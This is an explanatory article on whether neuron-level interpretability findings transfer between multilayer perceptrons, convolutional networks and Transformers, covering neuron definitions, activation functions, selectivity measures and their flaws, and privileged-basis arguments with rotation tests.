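# Do neuron-level findings carry over between multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks and Transformers?

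## What a neuron is in each architecture

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons by analogy with brain cells. Each neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects the next, until the network does its task well. Nobody decides beforehand what a particular neuron will respond to, so researchers find out by feeding images or text into a trained network and recording its neurons' outputs. They have found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles and to whole objects in image networks, and to sentiment or medical text in language models.

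Most of this work concerns three families of network. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the oldest and simplest. Convolutional networks became the standard tool for images in the 2010s. Transformers underlie today's chat assistants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this is why they are now the main subject of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by its internal parts.

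Small MLPs take little compute to train and are easy to analyze, but findings about their neurons may not hold for larger networks of other kinds. According to the universality hypothesis, similar features and circuits form in many different models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this under very favorable conditions, using five language models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. General findings could still carry over, since two networks could share hardly any individual neurons and still have, say, the same proportion of selective ones, but this has to be checked. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, showed in a three-layer convolutional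 network for handwritten digits that standard similarity scores can miss large differences in how neurons are organized. They left open whether the same holds for deeper networks.

### One forward pass through each network

An MLP contains only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the layer before. A neuron with input vector $\mathbf{x}$, weights $\mathbf{w}$ and bias $b$ computes

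$$a = \phi(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear activation function. The value inside the brackets is the preactivation. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe the weighted sum as a comparison between the input and a template: for inputs of a given strength, it is largest when the input has the same pattern as the weights. The bias shifts the point at which the neuron starts to respond. The nonlinearity is essential, because without it a stack of layers would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which a single layer could do just as well.

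Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has a preactivation of about 0.67. Another, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a preactivation of about −3.02. If $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, the first neuron outputs about 0.67 and the second outputs 0.

A convolutional network replaces most of these all-to-all connections with filters, small templates that slide across the image. AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew wide attention to deep learning, takes in an image of 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each. A fully connected neuron would need 154,587 weights to cover that input. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers a patch of 11 × 11 pixels and needs 363 weights, which the network reuses at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, or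 feature map. The first layer has 96 filters, each applied at 55 × 55 positions. Filters in each later convolutional layer take in channels from the layer before. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small window, which shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

AlexNet ends with three fully connected layers, which together resemble an MLP. The two architectures are also less distinct than they look. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that a fully connected layer is a convolution whose filter is as large as its input, so the filter has only one possible position.

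A Transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and turns each token into a vector. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers use a great deal, this vector has 768 coordinates. It is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds something. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the two steps of a layer. First comes attention, which moves information between tokens. For the token at position $i$, one attention head computes

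$$\text{Attn}(\mathbf{x}_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j W_V W_O$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one and depend on how well token $i$ matches each earlier token $j$. The layer sums its heads and adds the result to the stream. Then comes the MLP block, which takes in the updated vector and adds its own output:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{x} + \text{Attn}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}^{\text{mid}})$$

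In modern models both steps work on a normalized copy of the stream, one rescaled to a standard size.

The MLP block has a single hidden layer. In GPT-2 small it expands the 768 coordinates to 3,072, applies the activation function and projects the result back to 768. Researchers often call this block "the MLP", and it does the same arithmetic as a standalone MLP, but its inputs and outputs differ. A standalone MLP receives the whole input at once, and each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. An MLP block receives one token's vector at a time, after attention has mixed in information from other tokens, and adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues write that output as $\sum_u n_u \mathbf{w}_u$, where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $\mathbf{w}_u$ is a fixed vector of output weights. Each active neuron therefore adds a multiple of its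 fixed vector to the stream, where any later layer can use it.

The block also applies the same weights to every token, much as a convolutional filter applies the same weights at every image position. In that respect, a neuron in an MLP block is more like a channel in AlexNet than like a neuron in a standalone MLP.

### Activation functions

Older convolutional networks and most small MLPs use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero:

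$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

GPT-2 uses the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU),

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For large positive $x$ this is almost $x$, and for large negative $x$ almost zero. In between the curve is smooth and dips slightly below zero.

Many newer language models, the Llama family among them, have gated MLP blocks. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the usual form:

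$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}\big), \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-wise multiplication, and this combination is called SwiGLU. A GPT-2 neuron has one vector of input weights and one of output weights, while a SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. Its activation is the product of two numbers, and because the second can be positive or negative, a strong activation can be either as well.

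ReLU is the only one of these functions that gives exact zeros over a whole range of inputs. It turns the preactivation of −3.02 from the example above into 0, while GELU turns it into about −0.004 and Swish into about −0.14. This difference affects what "the neuron did not fire" means. Gurnee and colleagues count a GELU neuron as active when its value is above zero, which makes −0.004 inactive. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) measures how many outputs lie within $10^{-7}$ of zero, and by that standard −0.004 isn't a zero. With ReLU, the two rules would agree in nearly every case.

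### What counts as one neuron

In a standalone MLP, a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer's output after the nonlinearity, and it has one value per input.

Researchers define a neuron in a convolutional network in two ways. Feucht and Bau treat the whole filter as the neuron, so its output is a map rather than a single number. They add that some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" only for a single position within it. Under the first definition, a neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer produces 13 × 13 = 169 values per image. Comparing it with an MLP neuron requires reducing these values to one number, such as the maximum or the average, and these two measures can rank the same images differently.

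Counting every position in a channel as a separate neuron gives a far larger total than counting each channel as one neuron. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that AlexNet has 650,000 neurons. This must be a count of positions, because the first two layers alone have 55 × 55 × 96 + 27 × 27 × 256 = 477,024 positions but only 352 channels. The channel is the more useful unit for studying what a neuron responds to, because all positions in a channel share one template and differ only in where they apply it. A filter that responds to fur then counts as one neuron instead of several thousand.

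For Transformers, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can mean a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for dimensions of the MLP block's hidden layer, just before the projection back to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues make the same distinction by calling a value a neuron only if it has just passed through a coordinate-wise nonlinearity, and any other value a "unit" or "dimension". Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, apply one such definition to both language and vision Transformers. Each neuron produces one value per token.

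GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden coordinates each:

$$12 \times 3{,}072 = 36{,}864 \text{ neurons}$$

By the same rule, GPT-2 medium has 24 × 4,096 = 98,304 neurons, the figure that Gurnee and colleagues use. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the same way, which gives 80 × 28,672, or about 2.3 million, for Llama-3.1-70B.

Some papers don't follow this rule. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-2 small with 13 layers of 768 neurons, 9,984 in all. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, and the thirteenth layer is presumably the input embedding. Papers also use the model's name differently. The "GPT-2-Small" in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) has only 4 layers. A claim that some percentage of GPT-2's neurons do something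 is therefore hard to use without knowing which model was studied and what was counted as a neuron.

Bertram and colleagues developed a method that organizes neurons by their responses to stimuli, and they wanted to use it on mouse retina, mouse visual cortex and artificial networks. The method needs a table with one row per neuron. They found no "canonical neuron axis" in a vision Transformer, so they treated every pair of token and hidden dimension as a neuron. The model has 197 tokens (196 image patches and one summary token) and 768 dimensions, which makes 151,296 candidates per layer, of which they kept 2,000. This mirrors the position-by-position count in convolutional networks, and it suits a comparison with the visual system, where a cell responds to one part of the scene. But the 768 dimensions are outputs of a whole layer, with no nonlinearity acting on each coordinate, so Ferrando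 and colleagues would not call them neurons. Under their rule, a layer of the same model has 3,072 neurons. Neither definition is wrong, but they serve different purposes, and a percentage based on one can't be compared with a percentage based on the other.

### Neurons with several meanings

Whichever unit is chosen, it may respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls a neuron monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, meaning a property of the input that most people would recognize, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. This distinction depends on what counts as a single feature. Feucht and Bau discuss the example of text in capitals, for which a small model might have one neuron, while a larger model might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Whether the small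 model's neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "capitals" is one feature or three.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It could encode feature A as the activations (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (0.7, 0.7). When only one feature is present, it is easy to identify from the pair of values. But the first neuron fires for both A and C, and the second for both B and C, so both neurons are polysemantic. A and B together at moderate strength also produce the same activations as C, so the scheme is useful only if the features seldom occur together.

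This argument requires only that a network have more useful features than neurons, which could be true of any of the three architectures. Dravid and colleagues model the allocation of neurons as a competition, in which the features that matter most for the training task each have a nearly dedicated neuron and the rest share neurons. If that is right, the number of clean neurons in a network should depend on its task and size as well as its architecture.

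### Where the architectures differ

The three architectures differ in several ways that could change what a neuron does. The entries below are typical choices, and most have exceptions.

| | Standalone MLP | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing | None | Across image positions | Across tokens |
| Residual connections | Usually none | None in AlexNet; standard in later residual networks | Around every attention step and MLP block |
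| Normalization | Often none | Batch normalization in most later networks | Layer or RMS normalization |
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | GELU or SwiGLU |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent or Adam | Stochastic gradient descent | AdamW |
| Training task | Small classification or arithmetic problems | Labelling photographs | Predicting the next token; various image tasks |

Some of these differences are conventions and not part of the architecture. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) associates batch normalization with convolutional networks and layer normalization with Transformers. Batch normalization rescales each neuron by its own statistics over many inputs, while layer normalization rescales all coordinates of one input's vector together. But AlexNet used an older normalization scheme, and VGG-16, a convolutional network often used in neuron studies, has no normalization layers.

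Stochastic gradient descent moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight, estimated from a small batch of examples. AdamW, the optimizer that *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* used for its GPT-2 models, gives each weight its own step size, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

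The training task affects both what a network learns and how researchers can test its neurons. If a network was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, researchers can test its neurons against those classes. A model trained to predict the next token has a vocabulary instead (50,257 tokens in GPT-2), so researchers have to supply the categories themselves. The vision Transformers that Dravid and colleagues studied were trained in other ways, such as matching images to captions or filling in hidden patches.

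Anyone who compares AlexNet with GPT-2 changes all six of these differences at once and can't tell which of them produced the result. A few experiments are more informative because they vary one ingredient in an otherwise fixed network. *Bug or Feature²* tests each of its normalization variants with six activation functions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained the same MLP with different normalization layers and counted the neurons that the learned solution hardly used: 81 without normalization, 42 with batch normalization and 164 with layer normalization. The learning rule also mattered, but its effect depended on the normalization. Evening out the gradients raised a score for how widely the solution spreads over the neurons from 0.81 to 0.97 under batch normalization, but barely changed it under layer normalization.

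Layer normalization may have to be tested part by part, because it includes a trainable multiplier for each neuron as well as the normalization itself. In a further test on the first hidden layer, the experimenters removed the normalization but kept the multiplier and a trainable bias, and the solution concentrated on just as few neurons as before.

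## How selectivity is measured, and where the measures break

A neuron is selective if it responds strongly to one kind of input and weakly to the rest. Comparing selectivity across architectures requires a score that is the same for neurons that behave the same way. Most scores come from research on image classifiers with ReLU, and some change with the activation function or layer shape even when the neuron still responds to the same things.

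### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience. They averaged a neuron's activation over the test images of each class, picked the class with the highest average, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average for the preferred class and $\mu_{-\max}$ the average for all other classes. If a neuron averages 2.0 on cats and 0.2 on everything else, its index is 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Morcos and colleagues applied the index to an MLP with two hidden layers and to two convolutional networks, all with ReLU. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, chose it partly because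 it is differentiable, so they could add it to the training objective and push selectivity up or down.

Now suppose the same neuron's output is 1 higher on every input. Its averages become 3.0 and 1.2, and the index falls to 1.8 / 4.2 = 0.43. The gap between cats and everything else is still 1.8, and the next layer can cancel the extra 1 by adjusting its biases, so the two networks can give identical outputs. The index therefore depends on the neuron's resting level as well as its selectivity.

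Another problem is that negative activations can push the index above its intended maximum of 1. GELU can go down to about −0.17, so a neuron could average 2.0 on its preferred class and −0.1 on the others, which gives an index of 2.1 / 1.9 = 1.11. The problem is worse for gated neurons, because their activations can be strongly negative. Averages of 2.0 and −1.9 give an index of 39, and averages of 2.0 and −2.1 give −41. Leavitt and Morcos add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero for dead neurons, but that doesn't fix this problem.

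In a convolutional network, a channel's measured selectivity also depends on how its activations across the image are summarized. Morcos and colleagues first average each channel over all image positions. A 7 × 7 map with one peak of 9.8 and zeros elsewhere then has an average of 0.2, the same as a map with 0.2 everywhere, although their maximum values are 9.8 and 0.2. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compares several such summaries on a VGG-16 that recognizes both faces and objects. Averaging consistently gave fewer face-selective channels than taking the maximum. The same choice arises for tokens in a Transformer, where a neuron that fires on one word in a long text almost disappears in the average. It doesn't arise in a standalone MLP, because each neuron has only one activation per input.

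The index can mislead even in an ordinary ReLU network. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, point out that a neuron that responds to one image in a large class, and to nothing else, scores a perfect 1.0. They also found that many neurons in AlexNet score almost as high for a second class as for the first. One neuron in its second fully connected layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly. Across their sample from that layer, the average score was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the runner-up. Most images don't activate such neurons, so the average activation over all other classes is close to zero and several unrelated classes can score high.

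Morcos and colleagues noted that a neuron with a little information about every class would score low on the selectivity index, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which does detect such neurons. They found similar results.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked at where in an image a channel fires. They built a data set called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that belong to each of over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. Scenes and textures have labels for the whole image only. For each channel, the method works as follows:

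1. Run all Broden images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the data set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels both marked and labelled}}{\text{pixels marked, labelled, or both}}$$

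5. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the channel as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel. Ten channels that detect dogs therefore count once. Bau and colleagues use this score to compare architectures and to measure the effects of batch normalization and of rotating a layer's axes.

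An IoU cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose the images contain 1,000 lamp pixels and a channel marks 500 pixels, of which 60 are lamp pixels. The IoU is 60 / 1,440 = 0.042, so the channel counts as a lamp detector, even though it misses 94 percent of the lamp pixels and 88 percent of the pixels it marks are not lamp pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The method is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to establishing what a single channel does.

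The threshold solves two of the index's problems. First, it works with negative values, and adding 1 to every activation raises the threshold by 1 and leaves the marked pixels unchanged. Second, a local peak doesn't get lost in an average. But a channel marks only about 0.5 percent of the total area, so it can't score well on a concept that covers a lot of it. If a colour covered more than an eighth of all pixels, even a perfect detector for it would have an IoU below about 0.04.

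Network Dissection's results also depend on the labels in Broden. A channel that responds to something missing from Broden gets a low score, even if its meaning is clear to a person. Bau and colleagues checked this with human raters, using channels that people could interpret in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few words for simple shapes and textures. Network Dissection may therefore find fewer detectors in an early layer because Broden lacks the labels for them.

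The method requires a map of activations over the image, which a standalone MLP doesn't have. A vision Transformer has such a map once its patches are put back in their original positions. For text, researchers can label tokens instead of pixels and compute the same overlap.

### Do hidden layers contain object detectors?

Gale, Bowers and their co-authors argue that the usual measures greatly overstate selectivity. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and examined 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers. On the class selectivity index, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they sampled in the second fully connected layer scored above 0.9. They also measured precision, which is the share of the most common class among the 60 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a neuron an object detector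 if its precision was above 0.75. Only 14 neurons in the same fully connected layer had a precision above 0.9.

The stricter measures take all the images of a class into account. *Recall at perfect precision* is the share of the class that activates the neuron more strongly than any image from outside the class. Gale and colleagues call a neuron localist if its score is 1, which means it separates the class completely. They found no localist neurons, and the highest score was 0.08. *Informedness* is the share of the class that activates the neuron above a threshold minus the share of all other images that do, using the threshold that makes the difference largest.

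One neuron in the first fully connected layer shows how far the measures diverge. It has a class selectivity index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies and a precision of 0.98, so Zhou and colleagues would call it a Monarch detector. But that precision is based only on the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 of which are Monarchs. The data contain 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 of them don't activate it at all. Its informedness is 0.82, but about 99 percent of the images that pass the threshold used for that score are not Monarchs.

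Gale and colleagues found much the same in newer networks. They took channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and tested them on 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. Nearly every bus activated these channels, but so did many other things. For each channel, at most 58 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly showed buses.

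Defenders of the looser measures have a good reply to the 99 percent figure, which is that only 0.17 percent of the images are Monarchs. A neuron that responded to 95 percent of the Monarchs and 5 percent of the other images would have about 1,200 hits and 36,000 false alarms, so 97 percent of its responses would still be wrong. Any measure of this kind gives a low score to a neuron for a rare class. Because Monarchs are so rare, 59 of them among the top 60 images is more than 500 times what chance would give. Recall at perfect precision is also fragile, because one odd photograph among 720,000 can set the threshold for the whole class.

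One could also object that Gale and colleagues tested for the wrong thing. Network Dissection measures overlap with labelled pixels, but their bus test relies on image labels, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm. A hidden neuron might also detect an orange-and-black pattern that Monarchs share with other things. Such a neuron would be useful to later layers, which combine many neurons, but it would fail any test against whole classes. Gale and colleagues accept part of this. They conclude that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and they say that what counts as an "object detector" is a matter of terminology.

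I would therefore not read the two sets of numbers as contradicting each other.

No neuron in the AlexNet sample is selective enough to represent an output class on its own under the strict measures, but many still respond more strongly to particular classes under the loose ones. Precision and recall depend on how rare the class is, so researchers comparing architectures have to test both networks on the same images.

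### Testing the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 measures on vision and language models. It uses a neuron that fires for dogs and cats to show how a measure can fail. The right description is "pet", while "dog" is too narrow and "animal" too broad. Yet "animal" gets a perfect score if a measure only checks whether the strongest inputs fit the description, and "dog" gets one if it only checks whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron.

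Their two tests follow from this. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are right ones. Either change should lower the score. Only five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1, which combines precision and recall, always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

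Precision, as Gale and colleagues define it, fails when wrong labels are added. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall because they treat the neuron's activity as the thing to predict. The difference between a neuron's average activation on a concept and its average elsewhere fails when labels are missing, because a random half of the cat pictures has about the same average as all of them. The class selectivity index has the same weakness because this difference is its numerator. Informedness does too, since it is a rescaled version of the measure that Oikarinen and colleagues list as inverse balanced accuracy, which also failed.

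Cosine similarity passes both tests but still changes with a neuron's average activation, which is the resting-level problem again. Correlation is unaffected by average activation, and it also performed best on neurons whose correct description is known, such as output neurons.

The share of units counted as selective can differ several-fold depending on the measure. Lado and Dobs applied four measures of face selectivity to the same VGG-16. When they counted each position separately, up to 20 percent of units were face-selective by a ratio index, and at most 3 percent by the other three measures. When they counted whole channels, d′, which divides the difference between two average responses by the spread of the responses, gave the highest share, 35 percent. Yet when they picked equal numbers of channels by each measure, simple classifiers could identify faces about equally well from each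 set.

### Measures for language models

Language models lack classes, so researchers can label text by hand instead, for example by marking every token that belongs to French text. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts such a label from only a few neurons. If it does well with a single neuron, that neuron is selective for the label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used this method with labels for individual tokens and scored the probes by F1. Probes work in any architecture, but like Network Dissection, they can only find what someone has labeled.

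Another solution is to have a language model write the description. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and asked it what the texts had in common. A model then tests the description by using it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines a description's score as the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text.

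Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a serious weakness in how researchers compute this score. OpenAI's test texts mix a neuron's strongest examples with random ones, and the files list the five strongest first. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. A rule that ignored the description and predicted activity on the first five texts reached 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it didn't see the order of the texts, and Chen came up with the rule after looking at the data. But the result shows that a score of this size is no evidence that a description is good. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise found that correlation fails their test for wrong labels if half of the test inputs are a neuron's strongest ones.

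The descriptions do contain information. When Chen gave the same 400 descriptions to a commercial model called Jev, its predictions had a correlation of 0.197, which fell to 0.017 when the descriptions were shuffled between neurons. Chen also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits a layer's activations into more, and hopefully cleaner, parts. For 44 of 49 features, Jev scored higher on the stored test snippets than on ordinary text cut at random points, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Published scores may therefore be too high but still rank features correctly, though one scoring model and 49 features are far too little evidence to settle this. Chen also cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on random Transformers scored well on the usual metrics.

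A more direct check is to write new texts containing the concept that the neuron is thought to detect and see whether it responds. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this for components of a neuron's weights, comparing the neuron's highest activation on such texts with its highest activation on neutral ones. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that generated test sets favour descriptions that are too narrow, because nobody labels the other texts in which the concept occurs.

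*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had people judge five leading methods for describing vision neurons. The method that describes a neuron by a weighted combination of concepts clearly did best. It makes sense that a single label would do worse if many neurons are polysemantic.

### Reading a neuron by its effects

All the measures so far concern the inputs that activate a neuron. In a Transformer, researchers can also examine how a neuron affects the prediction. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, which the model's last step compares with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token vector, and took the kurtosis of the results.

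Suppose a neuron has no particular effect on the vocabulary, and its similarities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. Their kurtosis is 3. If 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens have a similarity of 0.3 instead, the kurtosis rises to about 16. A high kurtosis suggests that a neuron acts on a small set of tokens, but it doesn't show whether the neuron makes them more or less likely. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

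This measure needs only the weights, not text, labels or descriptions. But it leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers, so a neuron with a low score may still have a clear function. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) used the same kurtosis to choose six example neurons in OLMo-7B, a language model with gated neurons, and all six were in the last layers. Gated neurons need extra care because a negative activation reverses the effect of the output weights, so the same neuron can promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress it in another.

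A neuron may need separate descriptions of what activates it and what it does. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write one description of the texts that activate the neuron and another of the continuations it contributes to.

The output measure is hard to carry over to the older architectures because in AlexNet or a standalone MLP, only the last hidden layer connects directly to the classes. The maximum kurtosis, reached when a neuron affects only one output, also depends on the number of outputs. It is about 8.1 with ten classes and above 50,000 with GPT-2's vocabulary.

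| Measure | What it uses | Standalone MLP | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Responses to inputs | Works with ReLU | Needs one value per map | Needs classes, one value per input and no negative averages |
| Network Dissection | Responses to inputs | No positions to compare | Works unchanged | Images only, with patches put back in place |
| Precision among the strongest inputs | Responses to inputs | Works unchanged | Needs one value per map | Needs labels for tokens, or one value per input |
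| Correlation with labels or predicted activations | Responses to inputs | Works unchanged | Needs one value per map, or labelled pixels | Works unchanged with labelled tokens |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | Output weights | Last hidden layer only | Last hidden layer only | Every layer, direct effects only |

Every measure in the table requires some decision about positions or tokens before it can be used on all three architectures. Correlation comes closest to working for all three, because a neuron's resting level and scale don't affect it and it works with negative activations. A fair comparison would still have to use the same labelled inputs for every network and reduce feature maps and tokens to single values in the same way.

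## Whether individual neurons are meaningful units

Every measure in the previous section scores one neuron at a time. A neuron is one direction in a layer's activation space, and every weighted mixture of neurons is another direction. If mixtures respond to dogs or French text as cleanly as neurons do, there is no reason to study neurons in particular.

Neurons are special only if the layer has a privileged basis, a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The usual argument about where to expect one goes as follows:

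1. An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately, treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.
2. The hidden layers of standalone MLPs, convolutional networks and MLP blocks all have such a nonlinearity, so their neurons may carry meaning.
3. A Transformer's residual stream has none, so its coordinates should not mean anything in particular.

The claim about neurons has held up fairly well. The claim about the residual stream is true of the architecture but not of most trained models.

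### Why a nonlinearity singles out the axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, start from a network with no nonlinearity at all, $f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$. Multiplying the hidden layer by an orthogonal matrix $O$ rotates its activation vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network computes the same function as before:

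$$W_2O^{-1}\,O\,W_1\mathbf{x} = W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$$

A hidden neuron in such a network could represent anything without any effect on the output.

A nonlinearity removes this freedom. Suppose two neurons have preactivations (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the preactivations by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged because neither value is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer therefore receives different inputs in the two cases. The inputs also differ with GELU, which gives about (0.84, −0.16) without the rotation and (0.92, −0.92) with it.

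Researchers can reorder the neurons, or multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, without changing the network's output. Neither change mixes neurons. In a convolutional network, the axes are the channels, and a rotation mixes the channels in the same way at every image position.

This shows that the axes matter for the computation, but not that features will lie along them. One reason they might is that a ReLU neuron with a negative bias can remove weak, noisy values of whatever it represents. If a feature has its own neuron, the network can remove noise from it without disturbing other features, but if two features are spread over the same two neurons, a threshold on either neuron affects both features.

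Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a stronger result about pairs of networks. If an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) turns one network's preactivations into the other's at two consecutive layers, then every neuron the first network uses in the earlier layer matches a single neuron in the second network, up to a scaling factor. A neuron counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its zero point and its output weights are not all zero. For ReLU, the proof relies on the kink in its graph at zero. An affine map can neither create nor remove a kink, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide. If a task requires at least 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of the layer's neurons have an exact counterpart.

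Yamins and Nayebi accept that real networks almost never meet the first condition exactly, and also prove approximate versions. In practice, neurons in different networks can match poorly. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from different starting weights, then paired their neurons to make the activations as similar as possible. The similarity hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. A basis can therefore be privileged within each network but differ between networks.

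### Rotation tests on hidden layers

If neurons are special, they should be easier to interpret than random directions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this on networks for handwritten digits and on AlexNet. For each neuron, they searched a set of held-out images for those that maximize

$$\langle \phi(\mathbf{x}), \mathbf{e}_i \rangle$$

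where $\phi(\mathbf{x})$ is the layer's activation vector and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the axis of neuron $i$. Then they replaced $\mathbf{e}_i$ with a random direction. In both cases the images they found seemed to belong together. Among the digit examples, one neuron responded to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons.

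Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection, which counts how many different labelled concepts a layer's channels detect. They took the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognize scenes, and applied a random rotation to the activations. The rotated channels detected 80 percent fewer different concepts. Partial rotations also lowered the count, and larger ones lowered it more. The rotation loses no information, because later layers can undo it and give the same answers. A layer can therefore be just as good for classification with far fewer channels that line up with concepts.

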